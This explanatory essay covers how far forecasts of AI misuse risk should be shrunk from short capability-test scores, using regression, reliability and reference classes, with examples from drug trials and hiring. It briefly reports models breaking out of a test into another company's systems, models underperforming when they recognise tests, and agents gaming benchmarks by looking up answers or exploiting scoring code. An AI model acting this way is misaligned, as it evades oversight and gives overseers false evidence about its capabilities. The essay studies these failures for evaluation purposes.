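# How Far to Discount Real-World Risk Forecasts Based on Short AI Capability Tests

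## From a short test to a forecast of harm

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a model, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Safety tests usually cover skills that could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or sway opinion, along with general skills such as programming. Companies and governments then use the scores to forecast how much a model would help an attacker and how much harm might follow. These forecasts can be wrong for many reasons, because the test tasks often take minutes or hours, while the events being forecast may take months and involve many people.

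OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes questions, written by specialists, on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Some of these questions cover troubleshooting laboratory work. CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule), measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automated checks.

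Such tests are short partly because models change quickly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier models, the most capable ones, improve from week to week, while a large study with human participants takes months from design to results. Rushing can also lower the quality of tests. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its safety policy, says it finished one round of tests three days late to improve their quality, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Short tests are also easier to grade, because a computer can mark a multiple-choice answer or run a piece of code in seconds but cannot mark a year-long project that way. Evaluators use harmless stand-ins, or proxy tasks, because nobody may ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon.

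### How scores trigger safeguards

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments that drew on more than 100 experts. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these documents as a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

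OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI must then tighten security around the model and have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access. The Critical threshold covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced a revision.

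No quick test measures "meaningful help to a novice" directly. OpenAI therefore runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, and sets in advance the score that would suggest a threshold may be near. An internal committee reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, it can test for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", so the framework rests on an assumed link between score and harm. If the automated scores stay low, the committee may recommend no further action, so the decision can rest on the short tests alone.

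Acting on the results can delay development and take a lot of computing power. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it restricted network access, widened monitoring and paused work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on the largest planned run, and monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these measures partly because of Astra's scores and partly because, in July, its models had broken out of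 a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold.

When a model scores near a capability threshold, deciding whether it has crossed the threshold relies heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like.

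### Terms for relating a score to an outcome

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet and ordinary tools alone. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. If 10 in 100 novices complete a task with ordinary tools and 20 in 100 do so with a model, the ratio U is 2 and the gain is 10 percentage points. The two measures can leave very different impressions, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 gives a ratio of 3 but a gain of only 0.2 percentage points. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

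The base rate is how often, or how strongly, an outcome occurs in comparable cases, leaving the score aside. If one in fifty earlier attempts at a similar job succeeded, the base rate is 2%. A forecaster who doubts a score can move the forecast part of the way back towards the base rate. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

How far a test score should move a forecast depends on the test's reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how closely a repeat of the same test would reproduce the score. Predictive validity is how strongly the score correlates with the later real-world outcome. A kitchen scale that shows the same weight for the same bag of flour every morning is reliable, but its reading is a poor guide to how the bread will taste. Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, finds weaknesses in both properties, because almost no benchmark separates real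 differences from random variation in the measurement, and users read far too much into the results. Reuel gives the example of GPQA, which has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented a score of 87% on it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, and a buyer might go further and infer that the model can write a research paper.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. It can greatly change a score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a model that exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in the original test and 71%, on a single attempt, after other researchers gave it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

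### Four steps between score and harm

Forecasting real-world harm from a test score takes four steps, and the forecast can fail at any of them.

The first runs from test tasks to real tasks. Test tasks tend to have clear instructions and a definite right answer, while real work often has neither. Bengio and colleagues give two examples involving AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer with little supervision. A pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task. In another study, an agent wrote code that worked but needed considerable human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

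The forecast must next move from what the model can do alone to what a person can do with it. A novice may not know what to ask, may accept a wrong answer, or may ignore a right one. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people performed with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every uplift experiment to compare people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. When a model carries out an attack by itself, as the Hugging Face incident showed is possible, the forecast does not need this step and has one less source of error.

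A model can do well at each stage of a job and still fail at the whole. If a job has ten stages and the chance of success at each is 90%, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Raising the chance at each stage to 95% raises the total to about 60%, so a modest improvement at each stage can make a large difference overall. These figures assume that the stages fail independently and that nobody gets a second try. In practice, people repeat failed stages, which improves the odds. But a single stage where the model is no help, such as getting hold of a restricted material, can hold up the whole job.

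*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites a biology study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That odds ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% with the model, an uplift ratio of 2.7. Writing a plan is also only one part of the job, and a 153-person laboratory trial found that AI had no significant effect on completing several stages of the work itself.

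The last step is from ability to harm. Most kitchens contain a knife that could kill someone, but stabbings are rare. Harm also requires a person willing to cause it, an attempt, and a defence that fails. CSIS compares an actor's skills, money, materials and access to a ladder, and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI adds only some of the rungs. For example, it can produce propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it, or help to design an experiment without supplying the materials. A state laboratory starts near the top of the ladder and a novice near the bottom, so the same test score implies different risks for each.

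However, the image covers only whether an attack is feasible. It leaves out how many people want to do harm, how often they try, and what defenders do in the meantime. These factors can raise or lower a forecast. Easier attacks may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, while defenders may use the same model to find and repair flaws first.

### What reviews in 2026 found

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's scores before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They trace the gap to three limits of testing. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can find shortcuts to a multiple-choice answer or may have seen the questions in its training data. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Third, no set of tests can anticipate every way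 a model might fail.

Evidence on behaviour in use includes an experiment with models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. Both results show that benchmarks can miss important differences in behaviour. Neither establishes a correlation between scores and outcomes across many models, which is the evidence a forecaster would most like to have.

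Tests can also understate what a model can do in practice. Most of the examples in the review concern tests that overstate how useful a model is, but Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that some have underperformed in experiments, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Discounting a forecast to correct for overstatement makes the error worse when the test has understated the model's abilities. The review's evidence ends before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so its account of what they can do is more dated than its account of the gap. This is because a higher score is no better as a predictor unless real-world outcomes rise with it.

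Direct evidence on uplift is limited. Vaccaro and colleagues, writing in January 2026, list nine public evaluations of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical or related weapons and one concerns hacking. Four give no sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants, 25 in each condition. Only one made its data available. In the evaluations that yield a ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, the ratio ranges from 0.94, slightly worse with the model, to 2.5. Four evaluations report only that the effect was not significant. One of those had eight people in each condition, too few to distinguish a useless model from a moderately helpful one. All nine scored plans, answers or exercises rather than actual harm, which no experiment could ethically measure.

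The same paper proposes checking the stand-ins by measuring uplift on many pairs of tasks, one a harmless proxy and the other closer to the real danger. Researchers would trust the proxy only if the two results correlated. The suggested minimum correlation is 0.25, which is low, since one measure would then account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Elsewhere the paper requires 25% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The worked example uses assumed values, not estimates from data. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, but that would need results from many models on comparable tasks, and nine small and dissimilar evaluations are a weak basis for it.

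There is even less evidence on the step from ability to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Bengio and colleagues add that patchy incident reporting makes it hard to judge whether safeguards work. Patchy reporting also leaves few recorded outcomes to compare with test scores.

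Anyone who forecasts harm from short tests therefore faces three questions. How well have such scores predicted the outcomes they are used as proxies for? How far should a forecast move from the value implied by the score towards the base rate? And what data exist at each of the four steps for working out an answer?

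## The arithmetic of shrinking a forecast

The idea behind shrinkage comes from the study of heredity. Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* described earlier experiments in which large seeds had produced offspring smaller than themselves, and very small seeds had produced larger ones. To look for the same pattern in people, Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples in all. He multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the men's scale, then averaged the two heights in each couple. The population average was 68.25 inches. Children of tall couples were on average taller than that, and children of short couples shorter, but only by about two-thirds as much as their parents. For example, couples 3 inches above the average had children who averaged 2 inches above it. Statisticians now call this pattern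 regression to the mean.

Galton's explanation was that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average height is that of the whole population, so their influence dilutes the parents'. *Regression Toward the Mean*, a statistics tutorial, gives the modern explanation, which does not depend on heredity and applies to any task that mixes luck and skill. People who score above the average have probably had more luck than others, and luck does not carry over to the next attempt. An AI model that comes top of a benchmark has probably also had some luck, for instance in which questions were included.

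Galton also used the table to look up parents' heights from their children's. The parents of exceptionally tall men deviated from the average by only one-third as much as their sons. Regression appears whenever someone predicts one quantity from another that is imperfectly related to it. Since it also runs backwards in time, it cannot be a force that pulls each generation towards the middle.

### The best straight-line forecast

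Suppose a forecaster has records of earlier cases, each with a score-implied value (what the test suggested would happen) and an outcome (what did happen). A straight-line forecast for a new case has the form:

forecast = average outcome + b × (score-implied value − average score-implied value)

The best b is the one that makes the average squared error as small as possible. For any b, that error equals the variance of the outcomes, minus 2b times the covariance of outcomes and score-implied values, plus b² times the variance of the score-implied values. Plotted against b, this is a U-shaped curve. It reaches its lowest point where b equals the covariance divided by the variance of the score-implied values, which is the same as:

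b = r × (spread of outcomes / spread of score-implied values)

Here r is the correlation between outcomes and the values implied by the scores. Spread means standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average.

Galton's two fractions follow from this formula. The correlation between a couple's average height and their children's heights was about 0.47. Galton had checked that tall people did not especially marry tall people, and averaging two unrelated heights reduces the spread by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Predicting children from parents therefore gives b = 0.47 × 1.41, or about two-thirds, and predicting parents from children gives b = 0.47 / 1.41, or about one-third.

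If score-implied values and outcomes have the same average, that average is the base rate and the forecast becomes:

forecast = base rate + b × (score-implied value − base rate)

With a correlation of zero, the forecast is the base rate. With a perfect correlation, the forecast equals the score-implied value only if the two spreads also match. When outcomes vary much more than score-implied values do, b can exceed 1, and the forecast should then be further from the base rate than the score-implied value is.

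### Noise, weak validity and constant bias

A score can mislead because it is noisy, because it has little to do with the outcome, or because it is wrong by the same amount every time. Each problem needs a different correction, and forecasters often confuse the three problems.

Noise makes a score change when testers repeat the test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model's performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts in the test. A review cited in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that only 16.0% of benchmark developers reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models.

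The standard correction for noise comes from school testing. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, defined a pupil's true score as the average over an infinite number of similar tests, and estimated it like this:

estimated true score = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

In Kelley's example, a pupil scores 90 on a reading test with a reliability of 0.75, in a class that averages 66. The estimate of the pupil's true score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84. For a pupil who scores 50 on the same test, the estimate is 54. The correction also reduces the probable error, the distance within which half of all errors fall, from 5.4 points to 4.6.

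But the corrected estimates are biased for individuals, as *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) points out. If a pupil's true score is 90, repeated tests will average 90 but Kelley's estimates will average 84. The method is more accurate across the whole class because it underrates the best pupils and overrates the weakest. Applied to AI models, it would underrate the most capable ones, the ones safety testers worry about most.

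Kelley's formula estimates the average score over endless repetitions of the same test, not how well the test predicts anything else. If a quiz were perfectly repeatable but unrelated to laboratory work, the formula would leave the score unchanged, even though the score would be useless for forecasting laboratory success. The b of the previous section corrects for weak validity. Because noise lowers the correlation between a score and any outcome, a b calculated from actual scores already allows for it. A forecaster who applies Kelley's formula and then multiplies by that b discounts for the same noise twice.

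Constant bias shifts every score in the same direction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that produced correct outputs by looking up the benchmark's answers, exploiting the scoring code or finding shortcuts that satisfied the grader. Rerunning the test may well reproduce the inflated score, so high reliability doesn't protect against this bias. Weak elicitation lowers scores instead. Forecasters can correct for constant bias by measuring the average gap between score-implied values and outcomes, then subtracting it from each score-implied value before shrinking.

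Some errors combine bias with weak validity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the prompts, software and computing power used in tests often differ from those in real products. If the difference adds the same amount to every model's score, subtracting that amount corrects the error. If it helps some models more than others, it also weakens the correlation, and b must be smaller.

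### Ratios and a worked example

Uplift is a ratio, and ratios behave badly in ordinary averages. A model that doubles performance has an uplift of 2 and one that halves it has an uplift of 0.5. These effects are equal and opposite, but their average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the models help overall. On a logarithmic scale the two values are 0.69 and −0.69. They average 0, which converts back to a ratio of 1. A forecast made in logs also never gives an impossible negative ratio. For ratios, the shrinkage formula becomes:

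forecast = base rate × (score-implied value / base rate)^b

Logs do not help when nobody succeeds, because zero has no logarithm. The forecaster must then work in percentage points instead.

Now take a hypothetical model whose test score suggests a 4× uplift for novices on a dangerous task. In comparable cases, uplift averaged 1.2×, and the correlation between score-implied and actual uplift was 0.5. In logs, the spread was 0.5 for the outcomes and 1 for the score-implied values. So b = 0.5 × (0.5 / 1) = 0.25, and the forecast is 1.2 × (4 / 1.2)^0.25, or about 1.6×. Shrinking the plain ratios instead of their logs would have given 1.9×.

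The forecast also needs a range. Once the forecaster knows the score, the remaining spread is the outcome spread multiplied by √(1 − r²), here 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.43. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve in logs, 90% of them lie within 1.645 times that figure, so the 90% range runs from about 0.8× to 3.3×. Without the score, the range would be about 0.5× to 2.7×. A forecaster can still learn something important from a heavily shrunk score. Here the score narrows the range by only 13% in logs, but it raises the chance of an uplift of 2× or more from about 15% to about 31%.

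The 1.6× figure is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The average is higher, about 1.8×, because a ratio can rise further above the median than it can fall below it. The average is the right figure for estimating the expected amount of harm.

Shrinkage does not repair bias. Suppose, using the same numbers, that every score-implied uplift is twice as high as it should be. The right correction is to halve 4× to 2× and then shrink, which gives about 1.4×. Shrinking the uncorrected 4× gives 1.6×, which is 19% too high. Shrinkage would leave an inflated score-implied uplift of 1.2× unchanged, because 1.2× is already the base rate.

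One more calculation converts uplift into total risk. Suppose a share s of the total risk runs through the route that the model makes easier, and the harm through that route rises by a factor u. The other routes still contribute 1 − s, so the total changes by a factor of:

(1 − s) + s × u = 1 + s(u − 1)

If the route carries 10% of the risk and u is 1.6, total risk rises to about 1.06 times its old level, so a yearly risk of 1% would become 1.06%. The 90% range for u gives a total between 0.98 and 1.23 times the old level. Using the average uplift of 1.8× gives 1.08, and the unshrunk 4× would have given 1.3.

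This formula assumes that harm through the route rises in proportion to uplift and that harm through other routes stays the same. But when a route becomes easier, more people may attempt attacks, or attackers may switch to it from other methods. The formula also fails for a route that did not exist before. That route's share of the old risk is zero, so the calculated increase is zero however much the model helps. The forecaster has to estimate the new risk separately.

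### Kahneman and Tversky's procedure

Forecasters often have no table of past scores and outcomes and must rely on judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised a way to shrink such judgements, which they published as a journal article in 1979. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), the earlier report version, separates what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about outcomes in similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when these are scanty and unreliable.

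In their example, a publisher predicts the sales of a new book. The publisher chooses a class of similar books and works out their average sales, 4,000 copies, and how widely sales vary around that average. The publisher's impression of the manuscript suggests 12,000. The publisher then estimates how well such impressions predict sales, and moves the estimate from 12,000 towards 4,000. The less well they predict sales, the further the estimate moves.

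Most people cannot state a correlation from experience, so Kahneman and Tversky instead ask how often the publisher, given two manuscripts, would correctly pick the one that goes on to sell more. If the answer is 80%, they calculate 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and use that as a rough value for the correlation. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If both quantities follow bell curves, however, getting 80% of pairs right implies a correlation of about 0.81, and the forecast would be about 10,500. Under the same assumption, the correlation of 0.5 in the uplift example means that the higher-scoring of two models would be more helpful about two times in three.

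The publisher can multiply by the correlation alone because the ratio of spreads is 1. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of its rivals tends to predict sales in the top 5%, so these intuitive predictions spread out as widely as the sales do. Values calculated from test scores may spread more or less widely than the outcomes. In the uplift example they spread twice as widely, so b was half the correlation.

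Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that their estimates were already cautious, so they suggest a check. The expert estimates what proportion of similar cases would have made a stronger impression and what proportion had outcomes above the prediction. If the two proportions are about equal, the expert has not yet allowed for uncertainty. If the first is much larger, the prediction is more extreme than the impression behind it. If the second is much larger, the expert has already shrunk the estimate, and a full second correction would go too far.

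Shrunken forecasts almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept this drawback because a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. They think this is usually a bad trade, though it looks better when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

Kahneman and Tversky also report that people state ranges that are too narrow. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters did much better at predicting the next day's temperature, probably because they face similar situations repeatedly and soon learn the result. AI forecasters rarely get such frequent, quick feedback. Kahneman and Tversky therefore recommend calculating the range from the outcomes of similar cases, using the √(1 − r²) rule, though they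 say nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically.

### Choosing the comparable cases

The base rate comes from a group of similar cases, called a reference class, and the choice of class can matter more than the test score. With b = 0.25, the base rate has three times as much weight as the score on the log scale. In the uplift example, doubling the score-implied value raises the forecast by 19%, while doubling the base rate raises it by 68%. A forecaster whose reference class averages 2× instead of 1.2× will predict about 2.4× from the same score.

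Many cases in a broad class may have little in common with the new one, but a narrower, more relevant class may contain hardly any cases. For the publisher, Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic may be a better choice than all hardcover novels or the author's own earlier books.

Sometimes no choice of reference class is clearly right. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a philosophers' example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, one of the attendees, is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the former Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Nobody has data on Canadian former Scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

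Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for people who make many predictions. If two forecasting methods disagree about a large group, the forecaster can use the outcomes in that group to identify at least one method as wrong and correct it. The problem remains for a single prediction, and forecasts of AI misuse are much closer to that case because each concerns one new model and few outcomes ever become known. The most a forecaster can do is calculate the result for several defensible classes and report how far apart the results are.

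It also helps to be strict about what counts as a reference class. The blog post *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people use "outside view" for too many different kinds of argument, and recommends more precise terms such as "reference class forecasting", which means estimating a probability from how often similar events happened in similar situations. An analogy with one earlier technology does not meet that definition, because it provides neither a frequency nor a spread.

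### Estimating b from a few cases

With a handful of past cases, the calculation is simple. The forecaster converts each score-implied uplift and each measured uplift to logs, plots one against the other, and fits the straight line with the smallest squared errors. The slope of the line is b. The difficulty is how little a few points reveal about the slope. With n cases, its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is:

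(spread of outcomes / spread of score-implied values) × √((1 − r²) / (n − 2))

If the b of 0.25 in the uplift example came from five cases, its standard error would also be 0.25, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 1. A forecaster could not tell from those data whether to ignore the score or take it at face value. With thirty cases, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.42, and the forecast from 1.3× to 2.0×. Few studies of AI have close to thirty cases. *One Capability or Many?* describes a study of ten models that tested whether benchmarks for particular occupations predict results on GDPval, itself a benchmark of economically valuable work. With ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

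Medical statisticians have found the same weakness in a related kind of shrinkage, which corrects prediction formulas that fit a small set of patients too closely. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, estimated the shrinkage factor for a formula that predicts blood pressure a year ahead. With 262 patients the estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21. The smaller sample needed more shrinkage, but the amount was less certain. Riley and colleagues conclude that these methods improve predictions on average but are least reliable when they are most needed.

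Even a well-measured b may not hold in a new setting. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four formulas for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die or need intensive care, using data from low- and middle-income countries. The slope of outcomes on predictions, which corresponds to b, averaged between 0.37 and 0.85 depending on the formula, so all four made predictions that were too extreme. For the best formula, the slope expected in a new country ranged from 0.45 to 1.25, so its predictions might need to be cut by about half in one country and stretched in another.

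A forecaster with five cases should therefore start from a plausible range for b, drawn from fields with more data such as medicine and hiring, and use the cases to adjust it, rather than rely on the fitted slope alone. As a rough check, the forecaster can leave out each case in turn and predict it from the others. If those predictions are no more accurate than the base rate, the cases give little reason to depart from it.

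### When the formula fails

A straight-line forecast rises by the same amount with each step up in the score, but the risk from a dangerous task may not. If a novice cannot finish the task until the model can solve one particular problem, better scores will make no difference up to that point and a large difference beyond it. A line fitted across both regions will be too high just below the threshold and too low just above it. It is better to estimate the chance that the model has passed the threshold and to make a separate forecast for each side.

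The estimated chance of a rare, extreme outcome also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the uplift example, the bell curve puts the chance of an uplift above 10× at about 1 in 75,000. A curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) can have the same median and the same 90% range, yet put that chance at about 1 in 200. A few dozen past cases could not show which curve is right. When most of the expected harm comes from the worst outcomes, the choice of curve can matter more than the choice of b, and the forecaster should estimate the chance of a disaster directly.

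New models are also often more capable than any in the past data. The further a score lies from the average of earlier scores, the more an error in b affects the forecast, and the past data can't confirm that the relationship stays linear beyond their range. The base rate may also be out of date if it comes from trials of weaker models. A b estimated from chatbots that answered novices' questions may be a poor guide to agents that do the work themselves.

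Tests can lose value as models improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models answer most of a benchmark's questions correctly, only the few hardest questions still separate them, and the scores become less valid. Leaked test questions and developers' efforts to do well on the test reduce validity further. Kelley noticed a related effect in schools, where the same test separates pupils across several grades much better than pupils within one. A reliability figure is therefore of little use without the range of ability in the group that produced it. A benchmark may likewise correlate strongly with outcomes across five years of AI models but weakly among the latest few, whose scores are almost the same. Using the five-year correlation to compare those few models would shrink the differences between them too little.

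## Medicine and hiring: short tests checked against outcomes

Medicine and hiring both have decades of records that pair a quick measurement with the outcome it was meant to predict. Drug researchers call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint. An example is tumour size, used in place of survival. They use surrogates for much the same reasons that AI developers use short tests. A cancer trial that measures survival needs many patients and years of follow-up, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains.

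### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the patient with extra heartbeats. These can develop into ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes unless someone restarts the heart, so doctors expected that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes this reasoning. The drugs did suppress the beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether patients also lived longer.

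*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes the participants as 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts pumped weakly and produced at least six extra beats an hour. Before the main trial, doctors tried the drugs on each patient and kept those in whom at least one drug suppressed the arrhythmia by 80–90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. These patients then received either a drug or a placebo at random.

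NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The death rate was 2.4 times as high on the drugs. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The organisers had stopped both drugs early, in 1989.

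The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats responded to treatment, which should have favored the surrogate. Shrinking the forecast toward a base rate of "no effect on deaths" would not have corrected it either, because a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1 makes a large predicted benefit smaller but never turns it into harm. The right factor for these drugs was negative, and researchers could have learned that only by counting deaths.

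A much smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had the same pattern. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among patients whose heartbeats the researchers could still record in week six, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. These arrhythmia results left out patients who had died, which helped the drug look good. The researchers concluded that lorcainide worked against arrhythmia, but noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

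Doctors may then have applied the larger trial's result too widely. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 flecainide patients, whose arrhythmias began in the upper part of the heart, with 154 patients from a research clinic. Survival over six years did not differ significantly. The comparison was small and not randomized, so it is weak evidence that the drug is safe, but it suggests that the excess deaths depended on the type of patient.

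### When a marker can stand in for an outcome

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. In the wording that *Informed decision‐making* quotes, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria:

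1. The treatment changes the true outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. For patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who had the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

The arrhythmia drugs failed the fourth criterion. They affected survival by some route that a count of extra beats did not capture.

The fourth criterion is also the hardest to check. Researchers often test whether the treatment's effect on the outcome stops being statistically significant once they adjust for the surrogate, the formulation used in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*. A small study can pass that test just because it has too few patients to detect the remaining effect. Even a genuine pass does not prove that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, because a third factor, such as general frailty,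 may affect both. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a treatment can then improve the surrogate and still do harm.

Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding usable surrogates. The alternative is to measure two correlations. The first is whether, across patients, those with better surrogate values live longer. The second is whether, across trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. A good surrogate needs both, and measuring the second usually requires results from many randomized trials, or from one large trial that researchers can split into parts, such as countries. Doctors' hopes for the arrhythmia drugs rested on the correlation across patients, but the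 correlation across treatments turned out to be in the opposite direction.

The same distinction applies to AI. Novices who write better laboratory plans may well do better at the bench, because careful people are good at both. But an AI model that improves novices' plans may not improve their bench work. To forecast uplift, a researcher needs evidence from many models or many tasks, with the effects on both plans and bench work measured for each.

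With enough past trials, researchers can calculate what Buyse calls the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the outcome. Suppose that in past trials each 10% cut in a marker went with a 5% cut in deaths, and that 95% of trials landed within 12 percentage points of the cut in deaths this pattern predicts. A new drug that cuts the marker by 20% has a predicted cut in deaths of 10%, but the range runs from a 2% rise to a 22% cut. The drug would have to cut the marker by at least 24% for the range to exclude a rise in deaths, so 24% is the threshold. If 95% of past trials had landed within 6 points instead, the threshold would be 12%. With only a few past trials, uncertainty about the pattern itself would raise the threshold.

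A drug regulator uses this threshold to avoid approving useless drugs. An AI safety team worries more about missing a real danger, so it would want the threshold at the other end of the range, the highest score at which the data still rule out a dangerous uplift. A loose relationship between scores and outcomes lowers that threshold, which means more caution.

### Hiring tests

Employers have compared test scores with later job performance since the first decade of the twentieth century. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research, reporting how well 19 hiring methods predicted job performance, which was usually measured by supervisors' ratings. Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, had a predictive validity of 0.54, tests of general mental ability 0.51, and handwriting analysis 0.02.

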